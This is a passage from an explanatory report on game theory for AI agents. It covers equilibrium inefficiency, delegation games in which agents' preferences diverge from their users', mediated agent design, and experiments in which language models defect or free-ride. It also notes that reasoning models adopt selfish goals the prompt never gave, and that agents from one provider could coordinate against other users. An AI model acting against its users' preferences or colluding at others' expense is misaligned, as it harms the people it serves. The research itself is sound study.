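An equilibrium at a corner can still be inefficient, though, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where both agents are at corners. For games with listed actions, the theorem mainly concerns mixed equilibria. If every player randomises, the equilibrium is generically inefficient. In the video-call game, for example, the mixed equilibrium gives each user only 2/3. Matching pennies is an exception only because its payoffs sum to exactly zero. *Inefficiency of smooth market mechanisms* finds a similar tendency in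 markets with finitely many traders. These results don't measure the size of the loss, which could be trivial.

### Three different gaps

In the prisoner's dilemma and the search game, every equilibrium is Pareto-dominated, meaning that some other outcome is better for at least one user and worse for none. Predicting the other agents better doesn't help, because each agent has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the others do. *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* (2024) gives an extreme example in which the two equilibria have payoffs of (1, 2) and (3, 1), but another outcome gives both players 100. Closing the gap between an equilibrium and a better outcome requires changing the payoffs, the rules or the agents' objectives.

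In other games a good equilibrium exists but the agents play a worse one. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents can each either commit to a joint bulk order, which works only if both commit, or place an ordinary order.

| | Ben's agent joins (stag) | Ben's agent orders alone (hare) |
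|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent joins (stag) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Ana's agent orders alone (hare) | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each agent does best by matching the other's choice, so both joining and both ordering alone are equilibria. If Ana's agent thinks Ben's will join with probability q, joining is worth 4q and ordering alone is worth 3, so it joins only if q is at least 3/4. An agent that thinks the other is equally likely to join or order alone will therefore order alone, even though both users would prefer the joint order. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each agent joins with probability 3/4 and each user averages 3.

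Learning can lead agents to the worse equilibrium too. Garrido-Merchán analyses a milder stag hunt in which a lone stag hunter gets 1 instead of 0. One agent at a time reconsiders its action, usually picking the better one but sometimes making a mistake. With frequent mistakes, the pair spends 26% of its time hunting stag together and 43% hunting hare. As mistakes become rare, the share of time at the hare equilibrium rises to 99.995%. A payoff of 0 for the lone hunter would favour hare even more strongly.

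Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, ran four standard learning algorithms on another stag hunt, and all four settled on the worse equilibrium. The starting point probably explains much of this. Three of the algorithms began with each player choosing stag half the time, but in that game stag is worth choosing only if the partner chooses it at least two-thirds of the time. The result shows that such algorithms can settle on the worse equilibrium, but not that they would from every starting point.

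An equilibrium can also be Pareto efficient and still have a total payoff below the optimum. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. In Garrido-Merchán's version, each gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. In each pure equilibrium exactly one driver swerves, for a total of 9. Both swerving would total 12, but the driver with 7 would drop to 6, so the equilibrium is efficient. The route game in the next section has a similar gap between the equilibrium total and the optimum.

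Whether such a gap matters depends on whether it makes sense to add the users' payoffs and whether the users can compensate one another. If the payoffs are money, the driver with 2 could pay the other driver 2 to swerve as well, leaving them with 4 and 8 respectively. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) allows such payments and therefore counts an outcome as Pareto-optimal only if it has the highest total payoff.

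Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and gets an average payoff of 4⅔. Both drivers would prefer both swerving to this equilibrium, so one game can have more than one kind of gap between an equilibrium and a better outcome.

### Games where the gap disappears

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. The best outcome is always an equilibrium, because no player can gain by switching when no other outcome pays more. But the game can also have worse equilibria, like the old service in the video-call game.

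In a zero-sum game, there is no gap between the total payoff at equilibrium and the best possible total, because every outcome has the same total. As the first section explained, every outcome is also Pareto efficient, even one that results from the worst possible play, so efficiency is no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed comparing the worst equilibrium with the social optimum to measure how well a system works when selfish agents share a resource such as a network. When agents maximise payoffs, the price of anarchy is the optimum's welfare divided by the worst equilibrium's, as in the first section, and the price of stability is the optimum's welfare divided by the best equilibrium's. When they minimise costs, such as travel times, the equilibrium's cost is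 divided by the optimum's instead, so both prices are still at least 1.

In the stag hunt, the highest total payoff is 4 + 4 = 8 and the worst equilibrium totals 3 + 3 = 6, so the price of anarchy is 8/6 = 4/3. The best equilibrium also totals 8, so the price of stability is 1.

| Game | Optimum | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
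| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Search game | 18 | 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Chicken | 12 | 9⅓ | 9 | 9/7 | 4/3 |

The stag hunt and chicken have the same price of anarchy for different reasons. In the stag hunt, agents would avoid the whole loss if they expected each other to join, but in chicken even the best equilibrium is worse than the best possible outcome. The price of stability distinguishes the two games because it measures the loss that remains when agents coordinate on the best equilibrium.

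Some sources invert the ratio used here. *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* divides the best equilibrium by the optimum and reports an efficiency of 2%, which is a price of stability of 50 in this report's notation. Liu and colleagues also put the equilibrium in the numerator of the price of stability. A figure below 1 suggests that the ratio needs inverting.

Both prices also depend on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 100 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma changes no agent's incentives, but it cuts the price of anarchy from 2 to 204/202, or about 1.01. The ratio is meaningful only if zero has a fixed meaning, as it does for minutes of travel or dollars of profit.

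### How to read a worst-case bound

Researchers often calculate the price of anarchy for a whole class of games, such as the road networks that include Pigou's example or the bandwidth auctions in a later section. It then describes the worst equilibrium of any game in the class. If it is 4/3 for travel costs, no equilibrium in the class has a total cost more than a third above the minimum. The typical loss may be much smaller, but one user may still do very badly because the bound applies only to the total.

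A bound can also help diagnose a problem. If the measured loss exceeds it, the agents have not reached an equilibrium, and Garrido-Merchán suggests treating the excess as a failure of learning. A loss within the bound may just result from selfish agents playing the game well.

Some bounds hold even for agents that never settle on an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán singles out a 2015 result by Tim Roughgarden on "smooth" games. Let C(a) be the total cost of the current choices a, and C(a\*) the cost of the optimum. Imagine each player in turn switching alone to its part of the optimum, and add up the costs that the switching players would face. The game is smooth if, for some λ > 0 and μ < 1, this sum is always at most λC(a\*) + μC(a). In equilibrium no player gains by switching, so C(a) ≤ λC(a\*) + μC(a), which rearranges to

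C(a) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(a\*).

The same bound applies to the average cost when agents learn over many rounds without "regret", meaning that in the long run each does at least as well as if it had always played its best single action. This is useful because learning need not lead to a Nash equilibrium, as the previous section explained. But the agents must still meet the no-regret standard, and language models are not guaranteed to do so.

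For some classes of games, the price of anarchy has no finite bound. *Cities at Play* (Gairing, Vetta and Zhao, 2026) describes two neighbourhoods that people like best when half full. If the two are identical, the population splits evenly, everyone gets a payoff of 1, and the equilibrium is optimal. If the blue neighbourhood becomes very slightly nicer than the red one, a few people move, which leaves red too empty and blue too crowded. Both get worse, but blue stays slightly better than red at every stage, so people keep moving until everyone lives there. If δ measures the size of the improvement, the only equilibrium has welfare 2δ, while the optimum is 1 + δ. With δ = 0.01, the optimum is about 50 times the equilibrium welfare, and this ratio, the price of anarchy, grows without limit as δ shrinks.

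Small changes to payoffs can also make equilibria much better. Gairing and colleagues prove that, in their model, well-chosen improvements can guarantee that every equilibrium reaches at least 10% of the optimum. The total size of these improvements, measured by the area between the old and new payoff curves, is at most 0.81% of the optimum. The 10% guarantee is modest, but it is far larger than the improvements needed to achieve it.

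### When groups can deviate together

The definition of Nash equilibrium covers only changes by one player at a time, so a natural response is to consider joint changes too. In 1959, Robert Aumann defined a strong Nash equilibrium as an outcome where no group of players can all gain by changing their choices together while everyone else's choices stay the same. A group can be a single player, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. A group can also include all the players, so no other outcome is better for everyone than a strong equilibrium.

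In the stag hunt, requiring a strong equilibrium removes the bad equilibrium. Two agents ordering separately could switch together and raise both payoffs from 3 to 4, whereas no group can improve on the joint order. Liu and colleagues note that the prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium. This is because both agents would gain by switching together from mutual defection to cooperation, and in every other outcome at least one agent would gain by switching on its own.

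In chicken, an outcome where only one driver swerves is a strong equilibrium by Aumann's definition, because the driver who gets 7 would refuse to switch to an outcome where each gets 6. It is not strong under the definition Fligler uses, which requires that no group can raise its combined payoff. The two drivers could raise their total to 12 and share the gain.

*Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) proves that the finite games with a strong equilibrium in which any player randomises have measure zero, so a game with randomly drawn payoffs would almost never have such an equilibrium.

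A group that deviates also doesn't always improve the overall outcome. *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games* (Gogoi, 2026) studies a game in which transmitters choose among channels. Each transmitter's payoff is the number of its neighbours on other channels. Interference affects both neighbours equally, so a transmitter that gains by moving alone also raises the total payoff. The social optimum is therefore always a Nash equilibrium. Researchers had conjectured that it was always a strong equilibrium too, and had proved that no group of up to seven transmitters could all gain by deviating from it together.

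Gogoi disproves the conjecture for every number of channels from three up. In the three-channel example, 16 of 91 transmitters switch together from a social optimum. Each gains 1, the others lose a total of 16, and the overall total stays the same. Agents from a single provider might be able to coordinate a switch like this at the expense of other users, and a test that only considers one agent switching at a time would not reveal the risk.

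### Tolerating a small incentive to deviate

Since strong equilibria often don't exist, Liu and colleagues look for the pattern of play that leaves groups with the least to gain from deviating, measured by the average gain per member. They also ask how much welfare becomes available if each agent tolerates a small individual incentive to deviate. They define a pattern's exploitability as the most that any one player could gain by switching to a fixed action, and plot the highest total welfare possible at each level of exploitability.

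In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. In one pattern, a shared signal, such as a coin toss, decides which player defects while the other cooperates, so each averages 0.5. A player that always defected would average 0.6, so the exploitability is 0.1. The table compares this game with Ana and Ben's, where the same calculation gives different results.

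| Pattern of play | Total, Liu and colleagues' game | Exploitability | Total, Ana and Ben's game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A coin toss picks one defector | 1.0 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Both cooperate | 1.2 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 |

In Liu and colleagues' game, tolerating an incentive to deviate of 0.1 raises the total from a third of the optimum to five-sixths of it. Raising the tolerance to 0.4 reaches the optimum but adds only 0.2 to the total. In a stag hunt, tolerance does not raise the maximum total at all, because the best equilibrium is already optimal.

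The coin-toss pattern is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a correlated equilibrium. It requires a shared signal and agents that pass up a gain. The 0.1 gain from disobeying is an average taken before the toss. After the toss, an agent assigned to cooperate against a defector gets 0 and could get 0.2 by disobeying, so it must pass up twice the average gain.

Finding the best pattern is easy with two players and two actions but can be very hard with many players. Liu and colleagues prove that even with zero tolerance, the problem is NP-hard in several classes of games, including the congestion games that describe road traffic, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

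The large gain from a small tolerance also depends on the payoffs. In Liu and colleagues' game, defecting gains a player 0.4 against a cooperator but only 0.2 against another defector, so a small tolerance is enough to sustain the coin-toss pattern. In Ana and Ben's game, defecting always gains 1, so welfare rises in a straight line with tolerance. If their payoffs were rescaled so that the highest was 1, the same tolerance of 0.1 would raise their total only from 50% of the optimum to 65%.

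## Two cars choosing routes for their passengers

Sourbut and colleagues illustrate delegation games with two self-driving cars, here called Ana's car and Ben's car, that choose routes at the same moment. Each can take route A, the autobahn, or route B, the beachfront. A car gets a payoff of 6 for taking A and 2 for taking B. If both take the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. The table gives the payoff of Ana's car first.

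| | Ben's car takes A | Ben's car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's car takes A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Ana's car takes B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If Ben's car takes A, Ana's car gets 3 from A and 2 from B. If Ben's car takes B, Ana's gets 6 from A and 0 from B. Route A is therefore dominant for Ana's car, and by the same reasoning for Ben's, so both take A and get 3 each.

None of the other three outcomes makes one car better off without making the other worse off, so this equilibrium is Pareto efficient among the four, unlike mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. But the cars average a payoff of 3 in this equilibrium and would average 4 if they split up, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

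If the cars can randomise, the equilibrium is no longer efficient, because both cars could expect a higher payoff. A coin toss that sends one car down each road gives each an expected payoff of 4. Without a shared coin, two cars that each independently took A 80% of the time would average 3.2. Neither arrangement is stable, because A is the better choice for each car whatever the other does.

### Who takes the beachfront

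Suppose for now that the passengers' payoffs are the same as their cars'. Splitting up raises one passenger's payoff from 3 to 6 and lowers the other's from 3 to 2. If the payoffs are money, the passenger on A can pay 2 to the other, which leaves both with 4, and any payment between 1 and 3 makes both better off than sharing A. Without a payment, one passenger loses by splitting up, and since the game is symmetric, neither Ana nor Ben has a better claim to the autobahn.

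An unfair split is also fragile, because the passenger on B can gain 1 by overriding the car and taking A, which puts both passengers back at 3. *Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks* (2024) notes that routing real traffic for the good of the whole system can give some people longer trips than others making the same journey, and that those people may stop following the recommendations.

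Taking turns is one answer. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (2025) proposes a schedule that rotates commuters between routes from day to day. Users would need to change routes at most once a day and would not need automated cars. Ana and Ben would alternate routes and average 4 each.

But a fixed rota can give A to the passenger who is in less of a hurry. If Ana has a flight to catch and all her payoffs double for the day, sending her on A gives a total of 12 + 2 = 14, while sending Ben on A gives 6 + 4 = 10. *Urgency-aware Optimal Routing in Repeated Games through Artificial Currencies* (2020) addresses this problem for two parallel roads by charging for routes in an artificial currency, which travellers can save for urgent days. The operator sets the prices without an auction and doesn't need to know how urgency varies among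 the travellers.

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) provides some evidence that people can use such a currency. Online participants bid credits for a shared resource, and the study compared the results with a scheme that ignores urgency, as turn-taking does. Among active participants, the credits came close to making everyone better off, but that comparison excludes people who took little part.

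All these schemes need the travellers to meet repeatedly. They also matter more as traffic grows, which the section on fifty agents takes up.

### What the passengers want

The cars' payoffs may not be the passengers' payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues give the passengers a table of their own:

| | Ben's car takes A | Ben's car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's car takes A | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Ana's car takes B | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

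Ana likes the beachfront, and Ben wants the autobahn to himself. If Ana's car takes B and Ben's takes A, both passengers get their highest payoff in the table, so neither has to give way. But the cars' own payoffs differ from the passengers', and A is dominant for both cars. Both take A, and the passengers get 2 and 3, an average of 2.5 when they could have averaged 5.

The fault lies with Ana's car. If it maximised Ana's payoff it would take B, raising her from 2 to 4 and Ben from 3 to 6. Ben therefore loses more than Ana does from a defect in a car that isn't his. (If both cars served their passengers, there would also be a second equilibrium, with the routes swapped and 3 for each passenger. It survives only because neither passenger would gain or lose by switching alone.)

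### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish failures of control, where an agent doesn't do what its user wants, from failures of cooperation, where agents don't work well together. Either kind of failure can come from the agents' preferences or their competence, which gives four measures, each from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Meaning | Value when both cars take A |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How similar an agent's preferences are to its user's | 1/3 for Ana's car, 5/6 for Ben's |
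| Individual capability | How much of the payoff within its reach an agent secures, given what the others do | 1 for each car |
| Collective alignment | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another | 1/3 |
| Collective capability | How far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards their best total | 0 |

**Individual alignment.** With payoffs shifted and scaled as in the first section, the alignment of agent i is

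IAᵢ = 1 − ½ · (distance between the normalised payoffs of user i and agent i).

In the worked example, we subtract 3 from each payoff and divide by the largest absolute value that remains. The distance between Ana's payoffs and her car's is then the largest gap between them in any outcome. With the outcomes in the order AA, AB, BA, BB (Ana's car first), the car's payoffs become 0, 1, −1/3, −1 and Ana's become −1, 0, 1, 0. The largest gap is 4/3, at BA, which Ana likes best and her car ranks third, so the alignment is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

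**Individual capability.** When Ben's car takes A, Ana's car can get between 2 and 3. If Ana's car takes A 70% of the time, it gets 2.7 on average. That is 70% of the way from 2 to 3, so its capability is 0.7.

**Collective alignment** is 1 minus the average distance between each agent's normalised payoffs and those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the total payoff. Agents with larger payoffs count for more in the average. The cars score 1/3 and the passengers score 5/8. The passengers score below 1 because, although they agree on the best outcome, they rank the others differently.

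Agents have a **collective capability** of CC if they achieve an average payoff of at least w_ε + CC · (w⋆ − w₀). Here w⋆ is their highest possible average payoff, w₀ is their average in the worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the lowest average they could settle on given their actual individual capabilities. For two fully capable cars, a collective capability of 0.5 means an average payoff of at least 3.5. The definition applies whether the agents get there through messages, commitments or social norms.

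The final measure is the users' welfare regret, which is the highest average payoff they could have had minus the one they got. When both cars take A, it is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Better cooperation between the cars may not reduce it by much, because the cars average 4 from either way of splitting up, while the passengers average 5 from one and only 3 from the other. Sourbut and colleagues work out a case in which the cars randomise and average 3.5. The passengers' average can then be as low as 2.75 or as high as 4.56.

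### Perfect control with poor results

Sourbut and colleagues prove that passengers can fare badly even when each car serves its own passenger perfectly. For any x above 0, however small, there is a game with two players and two actions in which every agent has perfect individual alignment and capability, there is only one equilibrium, and the users' regret is 1 − x of the range between their worst and best conceivable average payoffs.

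A prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, for x below 1, is enough:

| | Ben's agent cooperates | Ben's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent cooperates | 1 − x/2, 1 − x/2 | 0, 1 |
| Ana's agent defects | 1, 0 | x/2, x/2 |

Defecting gains an agent x/2 whatever the other does, so both defect and each user gets x/2. If neither defected, each user would get 1 − x/2. With x = 0.02, each agent defects to gain 0.01, and each user ends up with 0.01 instead of 0.99, a loss of about 99%. The price of anarchy is 99. If the agents tolerated an incentive to deviate of 0.01, in the sense of the previous section, each user could get 0.99.

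Giving the agents similar preferences doesn't guarantee a good result either. Sourbut and colleagues show this with the traveller's dilemma. In a version with dollar amounts, each of two agents claims a whole number from 1 to 99. If the claims match, each user gets that amount. If they differ, both users get the lower amount, plus $2 for the lower claimant and minus $1 for the higher. The users' payoffs never differ by more than $3, so their preferences are almost the same. But if both agents claim 99, either can get $100 by claiming 98 instead, and undercutting a matching claim by $1 gains $1 at every amount above the minimum. The only equilibrium is for both to claim $1. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1, and so does regret as a share of the range of claims.

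### A bound on the users' loss

The four measures do limit how badly users can fare. For n users, the main theorem states that

regret ≤ (4K/n) · Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r\* · [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R.

The first term is the loss from agents wanting something other than what their users want. In it, m̂ᵢ is the size of user i's payoffs, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. Inside the square brackets, w₀ − w_ε is the loss from individual mistakes, and the rest is the loss from poor cooperation. The factor r\* converts the agents' payoff scale into the users'. R is a remainder for cases where the conversion rate differs between users. It vanishes if the rates are equal or, with a suitable r\*, if the agents have identical preferences. R also depends on collective alignment, which limits the gap between the best achievable average and the average if every user could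 get their favourite outcome at once.

Even if all the agents are perfectly aligned, fully capable and fully cooperative, the theory guarantees only a Pareto-efficient outcome for the users. That outcome may not have the highest total welfare, because the agents may weigh Ana against Ben differently from how an observer would. This is the problem of scale described in the first section.

The bound covers every possible game, so it is loose in many of them, and it is not much use for the two cars. It comes to 11/3, or about 3.67, while the actual regret is 2.5. Even the worst outcome in the table, both cars on B, has a regret of only 3.5.

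Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games with about ten outcomes each. They generated 25 games for each setting, varying one measure while holding the others at 0.9. The users' average payoff rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to coordination being easy in such small games. The pattern persisted in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds became looser. These simulations test the theory but aren't evidence about real agents, because the payoffs were random and the play was chosen to fit the measures.

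A second set of simulations tested whether an observer could estimate the measures from samples of play. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because estimating capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved but didn't. An observer can't learn that by watching the agents only together or only apart.

### Choosing which agent to send

In practice Ana and Ben also choose their agents, and the best choice for one may depend on the other's. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a "preference selection game" in which people first choose their agents' preferences, and the agents then bargain. They trace the idea to Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1960 that a delegate whose incentives differ from one's own can be an advantage.

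Suppose Ana and Ben each send an agent to divide 10 between them, and both get nothing if the agents disagree. Ana may do well to send an agent that refuses anything below 6, because an agent that just tries to get Ben as much money as it can will accept 4. If Ben's agent also refuses anything below 6, no deal is possible and both get 0. Users can therefore have a reason to choose agents with low individual alignment, and Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom.

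Picking a model has similar effects, even for users who never think about strategy. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, ran ten open-weight models against each other in five games. In chicken, the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 did not swerve in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions always swerved. Llama 3.3 70B did best when setting production quantities but was near the bottom in chicken.

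But users would have trouble finding their best choice. They don't see which model the other side has picked or what it earned, and Mammadli and colleagues found that extra runs kept helping to tell models apart until they had repeated a match-up about 150 times. They also tested several procedures that learn which model to field, and even the best, a simple one that tracks past results, did worse than the best single model. This evidence is thin, because each procedure had only one run per setting and the models were small, but it suggests that a Nash equilibrium predicts the choice of agents less reliably than it predicts the behavior of the two cars, which have a dominant action.

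Users also choose whether to delegate at all. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) let people in a negotiation use AI as an adviser, a coach or a full delegate. It argues that refusing to delegate can create an externality, because the other participants can also end up with worse offers. Delegating may change what people ask for, too. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly through programmed agents, and other work in which delegation made people more selfish.

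### The case for mediating that choice

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, a position paper whose first version dates from December 2025, treat the choice of agents as a game with its own Nash equilibrium. They call it the agent design game. A player's action is a whole design, including the model, the prompt and the tools, and the payoff is what the user can expect once the agents have interacted. Since the equilibrium of this game can be bad for everyone, they argue that a platform or regulator should mediate it, before any agents meet. (Mediators that act inside a game come up in the section on added rules.)

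In the paper's main example, two parties, here Ana and Ben, negotiate a contract through agents. Ana chooses between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one. Ben has the same choice and can also switch on a tool that looks up market prices. Ana's payoff again comes first.

| | Ana: strong | Ana: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Ben: strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Ben: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
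| Ben: strong, tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Ben: cheap, tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The cheap model is dominant for Ana, and the cheap model with the tool is dominant for Ben, so each gets 3.90. Both would do better with strong models and no tool. The tool is a net loss for the pair, since it costs 0.91 and adds only 0.24 to the value of the contract, but Ben uses it because it gives him a larger share.

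If the platform bans the tool, both choose cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85. The total of 8.47 is the highest in the table, but Ben is 0.05 worse off than before the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation can leave some people worse off, and suggest that a mediator could be required to avoid this. The ban would meet that requirement only if Ana compensated Ben.

A mediator can also pay users to choose certain designs, recommend a pair of designs, or control what users know. Sometimes it can change users' choices by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose two users need their agents to use the same message format but prefer different ones. If the mediator promises a large enough bonus to anyone who picks format L when the other doesn't, L becomes each user's best choice whatever the other does. Both then pick L, so the mediator doesn't owe either of them the bonus.

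Madmon and Tennenholtz then apply the idea to records of bargaining between 13 language models. Without mediation, the equilibrium choices are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models raises the total payoff by about 11%, but only if the platform also excludes Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model stays available, there is a second equilibrium that is worse than having no restriction. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for users who comply, raises the total by about 30%, or about 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers. The gains in these data depend on the mediator knowing the payoff of every pair of models.

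### When the mediator can be manipulated

Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss the objection that markets may correct themselves and that clumsy intervention can do harm. They reply that mediation isn't always needed and that researchers should work out when it is. A harder objection, from *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), is that users can exploit the mediator. That paper shares an author and a data set with the proposal.

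In Shapira and colleagues' leading example, Alice and Bob bargain through agents, and a regulator picks the bargaining rules that produce the most equal split. At first Alice gets 0.49, Bob gets 0.50 and the fairness score is 1.00. Alice then releases a new model. Under the existing rules she would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules under which nobody uses it and fairness is 0.990. Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46. Releasing the model has helped Alice and hurt Bob even though neither of them uses it, which the researchers call a "poisoned apple".

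They checked over 50,000 possible releases for each combination of game type and regulatory goal. Among the releases that helped one side and hurt the other, up to roughly three in ten worked this way. Letting the regulator ban a model, the simplest remedy in the position paper, made things worse at first. In bargaining with a fairness goal, letting it ban one model raised the rate from 25.0% to 40.6%. The rate fell again only once the regulator could ban enough models.

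These figures come from hypothetical releases and from models dating from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show that anyone has manipulated a real market. They also count any shift in payoffs, however small. The regulator is unusually easy to exploit, because it knows every payoff and automatically re-optimises its rules after each release. The objection is still serious, since a mediator that aims for good outcomes has a reason to update its rules. After 43% to 53% of releases, the old rules were no longer the best ones. A regulator that promised never to change them would stop Alice's trick, but it would then have to accept a fairness of 0.976 when 0.990 was available.

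## The prisoner's dilemma played once, by strangers and by copies

Defection is dominant in Ana and Ben's game, so Ana's agent can choose it without considering whether Ben's agent is clever, careless or broken.

An agent that cooperates may be rejecting one of the argument's premises. It may value Ben's payoff as well as Ana's, or have no instruction about whose payoff to maximise. It may expect to meet Ben's agent again. Or it may expect Ben's agent to make the same choice it does, which is more plausible if both run the same model. It may also be making a mistake.

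People often cooperate in this game, even with strangers. In the human data used in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), players cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the language models compared with them did not show this drop, and several cooperated more than people did. Describing the game in terms of blue and yellow, without naming it, did not remove the difference between models and people.

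### Models trained to reason

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared five pairs of models. In each pair, one model answers directly and the other reasons at length first. In the game, two players each start with 100 points and either keep them or give them to the other player, who receives double. The payoffs are 100 times Ana and Ben's. Each model made the choice 100 times.

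| Developer | Answers directly | Times it cooperated | Reasons first | Times it cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 3 | R1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-30B | 100 | Qwen3-30B, extended thinking | 0 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair. But reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated without extended reasoning and Claude nearly always cooperated when using it.

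Li and Shirado also produced the effect within a single model, using a public goods game. Each of four players either keeps 100 points or puts them in a pot, which is doubled and split equally. A contributor gets only 50 of its own 100 points back. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. This isn't a pure test of deliberation, because GPT-4o wrote the steps itself. In one five-step example, the last step was "accounting for uncertainty and maximizing self-interest", a goal the prompt had not given it.

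Li and Shirado also told the models that "future interaction" was uncertain, to avoid the behaviour that people show in a known last round. A model that cooperated had therefore not necessarily chosen a dominated action, since it may have given weight to its partner's payoff or to the chance of meeting again. Both models in each pair saw the same prompt, so the difference between them is real, but it may arise partly because reasoning models default to a selfish goal and a single round when the prompt specifies neither.

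When groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures seem to be the group's gain compared with everyone keeping all their points, and the maximum gain is 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o then contributed less as the rounds went on.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a longer game. Seven agents played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members split it, so when all seven shared a pot, each token returned only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor. Agents could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another.

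The four models without special training in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none ever gave 5 or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average and gave 5 or fewer 69% of the time. For o1-preview, the figures were 9.2 and 51%. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, averaging 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the high setting had only one run. This experiment doesn't test the dominance argument, because contributing can be in an agent's own interest when there are later rounds and punishments.

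The models in both studies are now old. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. But some current models still cooperate when defection is dominant. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played a prisoner's dilemma and were told in the prompt how many of the ten rounds had passed. Some models defected from the start, some defected only in the last round, and others cooperated even in the last round, when their choice could no longer affect later play.

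### Thirteen models playing copies of themselves

At McGill University, Sinishaw and colleagues tested how agents behave when they have reason to doubt that their choices are independent. They used two commercial models (Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna) and eleven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

In each two-player trial, the researchers queried two instances of one model separately, with different random seeds, no messages and no shared memory. They gave each instance the payoff table, told it to maximise its own reward, and told it that its counterpart was running the same model. Each instance then gave a probability for each action. The researchers rotated the actions' labels so that a tendency to pick the first option wouldn't look like coordination. They ran about 53,000 games in all, including team games.

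They scored each result by comparing the pair's total payoff, a, with three benchmarks. N is the total in the worst symmetric equilibrium, meaning the worst one in which both players use the same strategy. O is the highest total in the table, and W is the lowest. The score is

s = (a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and s = (a − N)/(N − W) if a is below N.

A score of 0 therefore matches the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 is the social optimum, and −1 is the worst possible outcome. In Ana and Ben's prisoner's dilemma, N is 2 and O is 4. If the agents cooperate with probabilities p and q, the total is 2 + p + q and the score is (p + q)/2, their average probability of cooperating. Two agents that each tossed a coin to decide whether to cooperate would score 0.5.

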